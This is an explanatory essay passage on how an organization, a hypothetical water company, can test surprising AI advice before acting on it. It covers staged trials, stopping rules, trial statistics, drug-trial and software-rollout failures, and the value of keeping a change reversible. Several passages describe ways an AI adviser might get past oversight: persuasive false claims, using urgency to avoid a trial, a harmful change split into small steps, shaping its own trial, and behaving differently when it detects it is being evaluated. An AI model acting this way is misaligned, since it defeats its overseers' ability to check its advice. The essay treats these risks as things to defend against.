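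They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For example, one estimate requires four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says the mismatches are unlikely to be fatal, because Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. Someone who needs only the theorem can use it now, but anyone reusing a step from the paper should check that step.

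The water company could make the same mistake with its chlorine. If a computer verified every line of the adviser's calculation, the engineers might think they had checked the recommendation, even though nobody had tested the old main.

### What a delay costs

When no direct check is available, the company has to compare the harm that a delay would prevent with the benefit it would postpone. Delay pays when

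chance wrong × irreversible loss × share of errors caught > chance right × daily benefit × days of delay

The left side is the loss the company can expect to avoid by waiting, because tests during the delay would catch some wrong decisions before they did permanent damage. The right side is the benefit customers can expect to lose while they wait for the company to act on good advice.

Suppose the director thinks the chlorine advice has a 60% chance of being right. One day of better water is worth 1 unit, an outbreak would do 200 units of harm, and a 30-day trial would catch 80% of errors. Waiting for the trial avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 200 × 0.8 = 64 units and gives up an expected gain of 0.6 × 1 × 30 = 18, so the company should wait.

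Now suppose the by-products are more harmful than anyone thought, and removing them is worth 5 units a day. Waiting 30 days gives up 0.6 × 5 × 30 = 90, which is more than 64, so the delay does more harm than good. A two-week trial would give up only 42, so it might still be worthwhile if it caught as many errors.

The share of errors caught depends on what people do while they wait. If the engineers set the adviser's document aside for a month and catch only 20% of errors, the delay avoids a loss of 16 but costs 18, even at the lower daily benefit. Additional time also tends to help less. If a second month of testing raised the share caught from 80% to 90%, it would avoid a further loss of 8 at a cost of another 18, so the company should stop after the first month.

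With a daily benefit of 5, the 30-day delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds about 48%, so the director only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. But if the director has heard the argument for the advice, 60% may be too high an estimate of the chance that it is right. In the earlier example, a surprising recommendation that the engineers found convincing had only a 23% chance of being right. At 23%, the same delay avoids a loss of 123 and gives up about 35 in benefit. The assumed loss of 200 is probably also too low for an outbreak that could kill people.

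Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat made this kind of calculation for drug approval in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). The usual American standard allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. To work out how strict the standard should be, the paper compares the harm of approving a useless drug, which exposes patients to side effects, with the harm of rejecting one that works. It bases the size of each harm on data about how much death and disability different diseases cause.

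The calculated best threshold for the chance of approving a useless drug varied by disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, regulators should accept a chance of roughly 25%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best figure was a little over 1%, stricter than the present standard.

These results depend on how the researchers valued each harm, and a looser standard might encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. But using the same threshold for both diseases is hard to defend. For the same reason, the company shouldn't impose one waiting time on all surprising advice.

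### Advice that cannot wait

In some situations even a minute's delay is too long. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and, when two are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have seconds to respond and cannot check the command.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew received instructions to climb from their onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS), while the cargo crew received instructions to descend from theirs. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

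German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The crews in 2002 needed this settled in advance because they had no time to work out whether to trust TCAS or the controller.

The case for obeying TCAS doesn't extend to urgent advice from every capable machine. TCAS can give only a few commands, and it gives them without arguments. Engineers tested those commands on a great many simulated encounters before pilots had to obey them. The chlorine adviser can recommend anything, and nobody has tested most of what it might recommend.

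The water company can still copy the useful part by writing a short list of emergency actions before an emergency. Operators might be allowed to raise the chlorine to a known safe maximum, shut down a works, or tell customers to boil their water as soon as the adviser recommends it. The list would never include cutting the chlorine. The listed actions can be expensive mistakes, but each one moves the company towards conditions it already understands.

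Software security is a harder case, because both acting and waiting can cause serious damage. AI systems now find flaws in software much faster than people did. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Installing a fix immediately may break a company's own systems, but testing it first leaves the company exposed to attackers, who may start exploiting some flaws within days.

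In the same month, several large organizations suffered outages, and many people blamed hurried security patches. The stated causes, as reported by Observer and in an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, support a narrower conclusion.

| Organization and date | Stated cause | Did anyone in authority blame a patch for this outage? |
|---|---|---|
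| Microsoft, 11 November | A hidden defect in a network fix from the summer, together with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | No; Microsoft did not explain what the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | A new router that flooded the network while a contractor was replacing cables | No |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | No |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | No |
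| National Security Agency, 17 November | Routine maintenance, according to the agency | Yes, the director of national intelligence |

Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. In The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), security experts and American officials call rushed patching a likely major factor in the outages. Their opinion is plausible for the outages as a group, but nobody has established it for most of the individual ones.

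The same article gives a figure that strongly supports sorting. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, and patching may have prevented others. Even so, a company that treats all 100,000 as emergencies will install many untested fixes for flaws that nobody was going to attack. It could instead install the urgent fixes at once and try the rest on a small number of machines first.

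### How the sorting can fail

Harmful advice may not stand out. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has often been unexpectedly right. When the adviser falsely reports that a longtime aide is disloyal, the claim looks like the earlier surprising advice that turned out well, so the politician has no special reason to doubt it.

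An adviser could also reach a surprising result through a series of ordinary steps. If it recommended cutting the chlorine by 2% every month, each cut would fall within the engineers' 5% range, but after 20 months the dose would be down by a third. The nuclear rule has a similar gap, because operators compare each change with a safety report that includes the changes they have already made. A long series of minimal increases could therefore pass unless someone also tracks the total. The water company should measure every cut from the dose it used before it had an adviser. It should also use the slow route for any advice that could cause severe and permanent harm, even if the advice looks ordinary, unless the company has already tested that kind of change.

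An adviser can use urgency to persuade, because it only has to raise the estimate of the daily benefit in the formula to make the case for quick action. "Every day you wait, children drink these by-products" might be true, but it is also the best thing to say if the adviser wants to avoid a trial. The company can have the urgency checked separately by measuring the by-products in tap water, which takes much less time than finding out whether a lower dose is safe. If the measurement confirms the danger, the director could shorten the trial or look for another way to remove the by-products, such as filtering out more plant matter before adding the chlorine.

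Even when staff use an emergency route in good faith, they tend to use it more often over time. They use it once for a good reason and nothing goes wrong, which makes the next use easier to justify. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design didn't allow for such damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

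Competition adds to the pressure. The essay about the politician predicts that people who distrust their AI advisers will move more slowly and lose out to those who trust them. A water company has few direct rivals, but its managers still have budgets and targets. To stop exceptions from spreading, the company can make each one expire after a week unless the director renews it in writing, and report the number of exceptions to the board.

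Sending too much advice down the slow route causes a different problem, which is that reviewers have too little time for each recommendation. If the company's reviewers have 400 hours a year, they can spend 40 hours on each of 10 recommendations or 2 hours on each of 200. With 2 hours, they will mostly read the adviser's summary and sign. Observer describes technology teams in a similar position, where security fixes, older projects and new AI work compete for the same people and often nobody is responsible for deciding which comes first.

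Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of these decisions were reasonable, because the warning didn't apply to the patient, but people who dismiss irrelevant warnings all day can easily dismiss an important one. Bezos gave a related warning in his letter for 2016, that people can stop looking at outcomes and just make sure they are following the process.

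The company can test whether reviewers are approving recommendations automatically by occasionally giving them one with a known, serious flaw. If they approve it, they have too much to read or too little time. The company can also fully review a random sample of the advice that took the fast route. This is a weak safeguard in any one year. If 2% of the fast-route advice is harmful and the company reviews 14 recommendations, it has only about a 25% chance of finding a harmful one. Over several years, though, the company could use these reviews to estimate how much harmful advice gets past its four questions.

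## Small trials with rules for stopping

The chlorine advice follows the slow route, so the company needs a trial, and it could easily run a bad one. Suppose the operations director lowers the dose at one works, waits a month and asks whether anything went wrong. Engineers who already believe the argument will blame a bad sample on a dirty tap and take a good month as proof.

### Designing the trial

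The company begins by turning the argument into predictions that a measurement could contradict. For example, it replaces the vague claim that "much of the present dose is surplus" with the prediction that, with a third less chlorine, every tap will still have at least 0.2 milligrams per litre of free chlorine (the part that can still kill germs) and by-products will fall by at least 20%. The best predictions concern results on which the adviser and the doubters disagree, such as those at the far end of the old main in August. A taste test would settle little, because both expect the water to taste better.

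The next step is to find the smallest trial that would show whether the advice is wrong. A beaker of treated water is too small, because bacteria grow in the film on the walls of old pipes. A trial in the old main itself would be very informative, but people drink from it. The company could dig up a length of the main and run water through it at the lower dose, in a yard where nobody drinks it. If that water stays clean, the company can try the lower dose at one treatment works that supplies customers.

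Somebody then writes the stopping rule, before anyone touches a pump:

- *End the trial* if any sample contains *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates sewage or animal waste. Operators restore the old dose within an hour.
- *Go back one step* if free chlorine at any tap stays below 0.2 milligrams per litre for two days.
- *Move forward* only after 300 clean samples, taken over at least a month of warm weather.

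Any operator may apply the first two rules without permission, but only the director may apply the third. Fixing the numbers early also leaves less room for persuasion. The analysts' fixed threshold may have had this effect in Anthropic's experiment.

The company needs a second works for comparison, because a cool summer would keep bacteria down at any dose. It picks two similar works and tosses a coin to decide which one gets less chlorine, so nobody can choose the one with the newer pipes. The laboratory receives numbered bottles and doesn't know which works they came from.

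If the results are good, the company enlarges the trial in steps, from one works to five, then 20, then 60. At each step it changes either the number of works or the size of the cut. If it changed both and bacteria appeared, nobody would know which change to reverse.

The adviser shouldn't design the trial. It might propose a works with new pipes because the records there are better, a winter start because staff are free, and a length of four weeks because that is customary. Each choice is defensible, but together they make a trial that the advice would pass even if it were wrong. This can happen without the adviser intending it, because if it has overlooked the old main, it will also overlook the need to test there. A microbiologist, a statistician and a few operators who haven't read the adviser's argument should design the trial. The adviser can suggest extra measurements but can't remove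 any.

*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes an AI investment adviser with a similar one-way restriction. A second AI reviews each proposed trade and can block or flag it, but cannot propose a trade or loosen a limit. Ordinary code enforces the limits, such as a maximum of $5,000 per order, whatever either AI concludes.

### Testing the adviser silently

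The company can learn something about the adviser before changing any dose. Hospitals test medical AI in *silent trials*, in which a system makes predictions about real patients as they arrive but doctors don't see the predictions. Researchers later compare them with what happened.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys have a blockage. The model had scored 0.90 during development but scored 0.50 in the silent trial, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney had the blockage, and the images came in a different format. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of patients.

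At the water company, the adviser could predict each week's chlorine levels at 50 distant taps, and staff could then measure them. Bad predictions would be a good reason to drop the recommendation, but accurate ones would be weaker evidence for it, because the works would still be using the full dose. A silent trial can show how well the adviser predicts the present system's behaviour, but not what would happen if the company followed its advice.

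A trial also has to last long enough. Pishehvar tested the investment adviser on past prices and found that over 14 days it beat an equal split among the same ten shares. For one version, the plausible range for this advantage was −2.8% to +9.6%, so the advantage could easily have been luck. Over 60 days, every version did worse than the equal split. Pishehvar plans a pilot with 10 to 50 users and modest sums of real money.

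### How often promising ideas work

Large software firms have run many trials with comparison groups. In an *A/B test*, a website randomly assigns users to see either its current version or a new one. Ron Kohavi, who led this work at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School summarized the results in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017). About a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, only 10–20% of experiments gave positive results.

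People at these firms had thought the ideas worth building, so the 20% starting chance in the earlier calculation isn't unreasonably low. The comparison is loose, since most of these ideas were small changes to websites, and a capable AI may choose better ideas than employees do. The company will therefore have to keep its own count of how often the AI's recommendations succeed.

Trials also help people recognize good ideas they had dismissed. A Bing employee proposed a new way to display ad headlines, but managers gave it such low priority that it waited more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

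### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the trial works sends in 300 samples and none contains coliforms, a family of mostly harmless bacteria whose presence is a sign that germs might be surviving in the pipes. If a share *p* of all the water would fail this test, the chance that *n* samples all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A works with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass all 300 tests less than one time in 20.

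Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which gives a simple rule for a trial with no failures:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of cases

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit has 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were above it, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. If one of the 300 samples fails, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

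The table applies the rule to the company's steps, with each works supplying ten samples a day.

| Works on the lower dose | Days | Clean samples | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 150 | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

If 1 sample in 10,000 would reveal a serious problem, there is only a 3% chance of finding it in the first month. One works would need more than eight years to collect 30,000 samples, while 20 works would need five months. The main statistical reason to enlarge a trial in steps is that small trials rule out common harms before many people drink the water, while rare harms show up only in large trials.

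The rule assumes that the samples are independent. If a technician fills 300 bottles at one tap in an afternoon, they count for little more than one sample. The rule also covers only the conditions of the trial, so 300 clean samples from January provide almost no evidence about August.

### Looking at the results too often

The engineers may also want to know whether customers complain less about the taste. If they test the result once, at the end of the trial, with the usual 5% threshold, a change that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. If they check repeatedly and stop as soon as a result crosses the threshold, that chance rises, because each check is another opportunity for a false positive. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that it reaches about 14% with five checks and 19% with ten.

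One standard remedy, Stuart Pocock's, uses the same stricter threshold at every look, about 1.6% when there are five. The other, from Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, requires very strong evidence at the first look and relaxes to about 4% at the last, so trials rarely stop early but the final test is almost as easy to pass as usual.

The company could also check after every sample, using a method that Abraham Wald developed for testing munitions in the Second World War. Suppose a good works fails 0.1% of samples and a bad one fails 1%. The method tracks the likelihood ratio of good to bad. Each clean sample multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. The company accepts the works when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps both kinds of error to about 5%. With no failures, it would accept the works after 326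 samples. One failure would add about 254 samples, and two failures near the start would lead the company to reject the works.

The same problem arises when people repeat a whole trial. If the adviser can explain away each failure and ask for another try, for up to three attempts in total, the share of wrong recommendations that pass at least once rises from the 10% assumed earlier to about 27%. A convincing recommendation that passes then has about a 52% chance of being right, instead of 73%, so the company has to count the failed attempts too.

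The strict thresholds should apply to expanding the trial. Stopping for possible harm should require much less evidence, because a false alarm means only a few more weeks at the old dose.

### Two drug trials that went wrong

Medicine has the longest experience with enlarging trials in steps. A phase 1 trial gives a new drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in up to about 3,000 patients. Phase 4 continues after approval, because a side effect that strikes 1 person in 2,000 might not appear among 3,000 patients.

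On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first humans to receive TGN1412, an antibody meant to stimulate certain immune cells. Their dose was 500 times smaller than one found safe in animals (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the drug at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00. Symptoms began one to two hours after each dose, and by midnight all six needed intensive care.

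Waiting a few hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had objected to the short intervals between doses. According to the application, nobody had used a formal statistical assessment to choose the number of participants. The committee asked for an immunologist's opinion and received three responses. The only one that directly addressed the trial's design was on the developer's own notepaper, and it described the risk of the reaction that later occurred as low. A water company would repeat this mistake if it asked its adviser whether the trial is safe.

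A British inquiry then recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting for any reaction before treating others, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports. European regulators issued their first guideline on these trials in 2007.

The second disaster happened in January 2016 in Rennes, France, in a trial of a drug called BIA 10-2474. The French medicines agency, ANSM, set up an expert committee, which found that the trial had followed the rules then in force. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) describes a careful start, with a first dose of only 0.25 mg. In the single-dose part of the trial, one volunteer took the drug before the rest of the group.

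In the part with daily doses, whole groups took the drug at once. The groups received 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg, and then 50. On the evening of the fifth day at 50 mg, one volunteer went to hospital in serious condition. The other five took another dose at eight the next morning, before the results of his brain scan were available. All five went to hospital within days. The first man died, and two others still had neurological symptoms when they left hospital.

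The protocol's stopping rule didn't help, because it required severe reactions in four members of a group of eight. Two of the eight were taking a placebo, so four of the six people on the drug would have had to fall badly ill. When the staff began giving 50 mg, they had blood-level data only up to the 10 mg group. The drug already blocked its target almost completely at 5 mg, so there was little reason to go so much higher. The plan, based on animal data, had allowed for 100 mg, and nobody revised it when the human data came in.

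Regulators revised the European guideline after Rennes. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now sets out these precautions:

- Healthy volunteers normally start below the dose that researchers expect to have the drug's intended effect, with a further margin for uncertainty.
- One person receives the drug first in each group, including groups that take repeated doses. Staff then wait, and review the results before treating the others.
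- Researchers review the data from each group before the next begins. They may take longer over this if new data call for it, but they need formal approval to shorten it.
- Dosing stops after one serious reaction, or after severe reactions in two members of a group. Researchers may not repeat a dose that triggered a rule.

One remaining weakness is that a reaction counts only if somebody considers it at least possibly related to the drug, and in Rennes the staff apparently didn't think so at first. The company should therefore base its stopping rule on the measurement alone. If a sample contains *E. coli*, the company should go back to the old dose, and people can discuss afterwards whether a dirty tap contaminated the sample.

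After Rennes, the French committee wanted smaller increases near the top of the range, where the danger is greater. By the same reasoning, the chlorine cut might go from 10% to 20%, then 27%, then 33%. If by-products have already fallen to the target at 20%, the company can stop there, even if the adviser recommended a larger cut.

These precautions don't have to take long. When researchers first tested molnupiravir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, a small first group took it a day or so before the rest, and three groups at rising doses had taken it within about ten days. *Accelerated first-in-human clinical trial of EIDD-2801/MK-4482 (molnupiravir)* reports that reviewers met on the day each group left the clinic, even on weekends. Disasters are also rare. A speaker quoted in *EUFEMED London Conference 2017* counted 12 reported deaths in phase 1 trials worldwide over 50 years. The drug being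 tested may have caused five of them, or about 1 death per 500,000 participants.

### Permission that grows with the record

A drug trial ends in approval or rejection, but aviation regulators have a more gradual system for airliners with two engines. If one engine fails over an ocean, the other has to carry the aircraft to an airport. From 1953, American rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, as its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) recounts. These longer flights are called *ETOPS*.

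A manufacturer can qualify through experience in service. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the worldwide fleet with the same combination of aircraft and engine must normally have flown at least 250,000 engine-hours, with in-flight shutdowns over the past year within the permitted rate. The last column below shows an estimate of the chance that the second engine also stops on the way to safety, calculated by multiplying the permitted shutdown rate by the length of the diversion. For flights beyond 180 minutes, the diversion is assumed to take five hours.

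| Permitted distance from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | About 1 in 20,000 |

Longer diversions require a better record of engine reliability, so flying farther from an airport doesn't increase the estimated risk of both engines failing. The estimate assumes that the engines fail independently. Because contaminated fuel could stop both at once, the FAA also examines fuel systems, maintenance and crew procedures, and approves each airline separately from the aircraft.

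Regulators counted shutdowns of a single engine instead of waiting to count crashes. Such shutdowns are much more common and usually harmless. The water company can likewise count low chlorine readings long before anyone falls ill. Federal rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, set shutdown rates that the fleet has to stay within after approval, and the company can set a similar limit for low readings. If low readings became more common at 20 works, the company would pause before adding more works, even if every water sample was still free of bacteria.

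New aircraft can get ETOPS approval faster if the manufacturer replaces service experience with more testing. It must run the propulsion system through a validation test and then take it apart for inspection, test new technology separately, and fly maximum-length diversions on one engine. A middle route requires 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of these tests. The company could similarly shorten the record it needs by running the length of old main at the lowest dose in heated water.

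The record applies to a particular combination of aircraft and engine. If the adviser's developer replaces the underlying model, the company should treat the new version as a new engine, even if it has the same name. The old version's record can justify a shorter trial, but not 60 works on the first day.

### A software update for everyone at once

Many software companies release changes in stages, starting with their own staff, then a few customers, then more. The security company CrowdStrike did this with new versions of its program. But the program also used small data files listing signs of attack to look for, and CrowdStrike sent these to all customers at once to allow a quick response to new threats.

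On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed millions of Windows computers around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file was released at 04:09 UTC and withdrawn at 05:27, so it was available for only 78 minutes. It took ten days to get about 99% of the affected program's installations back online.

The file format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. During testing and in earlier files, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value. One of the July files contained a specific condition there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024).

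CrowdStrike had trusted the file partly because four earlier ones had worked. By the arithmetic above, four successes rule out only failure rates above about 53%. These four were even weaker evidence, because none had used the broken part. Similarly, four successful months at works with new pipes would be no evidence about the old main.

CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too. It sends each file to a small group first, watches for problems, and waits before either releasing the file to a larger group or withdrawing it. Customers can choose when to receive it. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them.

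In late 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, was still releasing configuration changes to its whole network at once. Such changes triggered two failures. The first, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). By 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes in steps, with automatic checks that reverse a change if traffic suffers. One of its systems began this process more than 50 times in a week, so staged release can be fast when computers do the checking and harm appears quickly.

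The water company should look for similar gaps. It might test every new dose at one treatment works, yet let the adviser send a revised settings file to all the dosing pumps on the same night. That file can change chlorine levels as much as a new policy can.

It also has to decide who goes first. Cloudflare starts one of its systems with non-paying customers. That may be fair for a free web service, but people can't choose their water supplier, and a poor town shouldn't have to go first just because it complains less. The first waterworks should be one that doesn't serve a hospital and where staff can detect trouble early and supply other water quickly.

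### Harms that a small trial misses

Even a well-designed trial can approve bad advice. Rare harms are the simplest case, because the company can use the 3/n rule to work out how many samples it would need. It can keep sampling after all 60 works have changed, as drug companies do in phase 4, and watch for more common warning signs such as low chlorine. Watching for warning signs helps only if the rare harm has one and somebody has identified it.

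Delayed harms are harder to catch. In Rennes, six people had taken a single 100 mg dose without the brain damage that later appeared after five daily doses of 50 mg. The French committee thought the drug had probably built up in the brain. In a trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that Attarwala also reviews, people took the drug for weeks before liver damage became apparent, and five died. A larger trial of the same length might have missed both problems. The company can keep the first works a year ahead of most of the others, so that slow growth in the pipes appears there first. A year's lead will not reveal a harm that takes five years to appear. To guard against that, the company would have to speed up the process in the test pipe or keep the means to reverse the change.

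Other harms depend on how many works are affected at once. When one works has trouble, its neighbours can send water and the laboratory can test extra samples the same day. If a hot week causes trouble at all 60, no neighbour has clean water to spare and the laboratory has a queue. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem because a technician can repair one crashed computer quickly, but not thousands at once. The water company can limit the damage by keeping perhaps ten works permanently on the old dose. These would provide emergency water and a lasting comparison, but their customers would never benefit from the advice if it is good. The company can also rehearse a failure at many works before expanding the change.

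The system under test may also behave differently during the trial. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. American regulators said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading AI models could distinguish test conversations from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. People also change their behaviour during trials, and operators who know their plant is being tested may check the pumps twice as often.

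If the adviser has recommended a fixed dose, this is fairly easy to deal with. The operators set the pumps without the adviser's further involvement, and being in a trial doesn't change how bacteria respond to the dose. Operators at the comparison works can make the same extra checks. But if the adviser adjusts the pumps every hour, the company is testing the adviser's behaviour as well as a dose. The company can conceal which works are on trial, take samples without notice and use ordinary code to keep the dose above a fixed minimum. None of this guarantees that the adviser will behave the same way next year, so the surprise samples and the minimum dose have to stay in place for as long as it controls the pumps.

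## Keeping a way back

The stopping rules for the chlorine trial require operators to restore the old dose. They can do this only while the company still has enough chlorine, working pumps and someone who knows the old settings. If the change succeeds, the company may lose all three, because managers see little reason to keep paying for things nobody uses.

### Three measures of reversibility

People tend to sort decisions into reversible and irreversible ones, but few decisions fit neatly into either group. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) notes that irreversibility remains poorly defined, since time moves only forward and any loss is in a sense irreversible. It is more useful to ask what undoing a change would cost, how long it would take, and whether anybody would still be able to do it. For the chlorine cut, plausible answers look like this:

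| What the company would have to undo | Cost | Time | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower setting on a dosing pump | Almost nothing | Minutes at the pump, hours or days at distant taps | Any operator |
| Bacterial film in the old main | A flushing crew and wasted water | Weeks | A specialist contractor |
| The sale of the larger dosing pumps | New pumps for 60 works | Months | The manufacturer, if it still makes them |
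| The departure of operators who knew the old settings | Recruitment and training | A year or more | Perhaps nobody, if they left no records |
| An illness | Treatment and compensation | Some patients never recover | Nobody |

The adviser could truthfully say that an operator can restore the dose within an hour, but customers may be at risk for much longer. A laboratory needs about a day to grow *E. coli* from a sample. If the full dose then takes two days to reach the end of the old main, people there drink unsafe water for at least three days. The company should therefore measure recovery time from when the harm begins.

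Undoing a change may also restore only part of what was there before. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A new forest may grow there and look much like the old one but have different ecological features. Similarly, going back to the old dose may not be enough to clean a pipe in which bacteria have had a year to grow.

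### What the chance to change course is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step has a hidden drawback, even for somebody who doesn't mind taking risks. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a piece of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now or later, but cannot undo the development. Between periods, the owner learns how much the undeveloped land is worth.

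An owner who waits can use this information, while an owner who has already built on the land can't. Cost-benefit analysts often missed the difference because they replaced the unknown future benefit with its average and compared the two choices as if nobody would learn anything. Fisher admits that he had done this himself. What their method leaves out is the *option value*:

option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing before learning

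It can't be negative, because a person who has learned something can always make the same choice as before.

Suppose the chlorine advice has a 60% chance of being right. Adopting it at all 60 works gains 100 units if it is right and loses 200 if it is wrong. Adopting it at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and refusing it is worth 0, so a director who had to decide today should refuse. If the director could first learn whether the advice was right, free and without delay, the company would adopt it only when it was right. That would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the option value is 60.

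In practice the company has to give something up to get the information. It tries the lower dose at six works, a tenth of the total. Suppose the trial always shows whether the advice is right, and the delay reduces the remaining gain by a tenth. If the advice is right, the company gains 10 during the trial and 81 of the remaining 90 afterwards, for a total of 91. If the advice is wrong, it loses 20 and stops. The expected value of the trial is 0.6 × 91 − 0.4 × 20 = 46.6.

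This assumes a perfect trial. If the trial passes bad advice 30% of the time, the company loses the other 180 units in those cases, and the value falls to 25.

| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Adopt at all 60 works at once | −20 |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Trial at six works that always reveals the truth | 46.6 |
| The same trial, passing 30% of bad advice | 25 |
| The same trial, passing about 65% of bad advice | 0 |

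Keeping a way back after the trial is also worth something. Suppose 30% of bad advice passes the trial, but the company still has its old pumps and trained staff when the trouble appears at all 60 works. If they let it avoid half of the remaining loss, the value rises from 25 to 35.8, so the company should be willing to pay up to 10.8 units to keep them.

This result depends heavily on the 60% figure. If the chance is instead 23%, as calculated earlier for a surprising recommendation with a convincing argument, the trial that passes 30% of bad advice is worth −36, and refusing would be better. Trying the change at six works and then making it immediately at the other 54 would be worthwhile only if the trial passed less than about 4% of bad advice. Few trials are that good, which is another reason to start with one works and expand in several steps.

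Option value can also distract people from more basic questions. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation, but valuing the forests properly mattered considerably more. The company would likewise gain more from carefully estimating the harm from an outbreak than from refining a calculation built on a guess of 200.

### Learning without acting

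Waiting has value only if people learn something and remain free to act on it. Economists disagree about what this implies for AI. In *Regulating transformative technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Joshua Gans objects that this model assumes people can discover the harms without using the technology. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, Gans thinks some harms, such as lost jobs or disrupted schools, are hard to assess before people use AI. If so, a pause would delay both the learning and the benefits, so society should adopt AI faster.

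Gans's argument is much weaker if nobody can undo the adoption, because people would discover the harm too late to act. For the water company, the argument is a reason to move soon from the test pipe to a trial at a real works, but also a strong reason to keep the adoption reversible.

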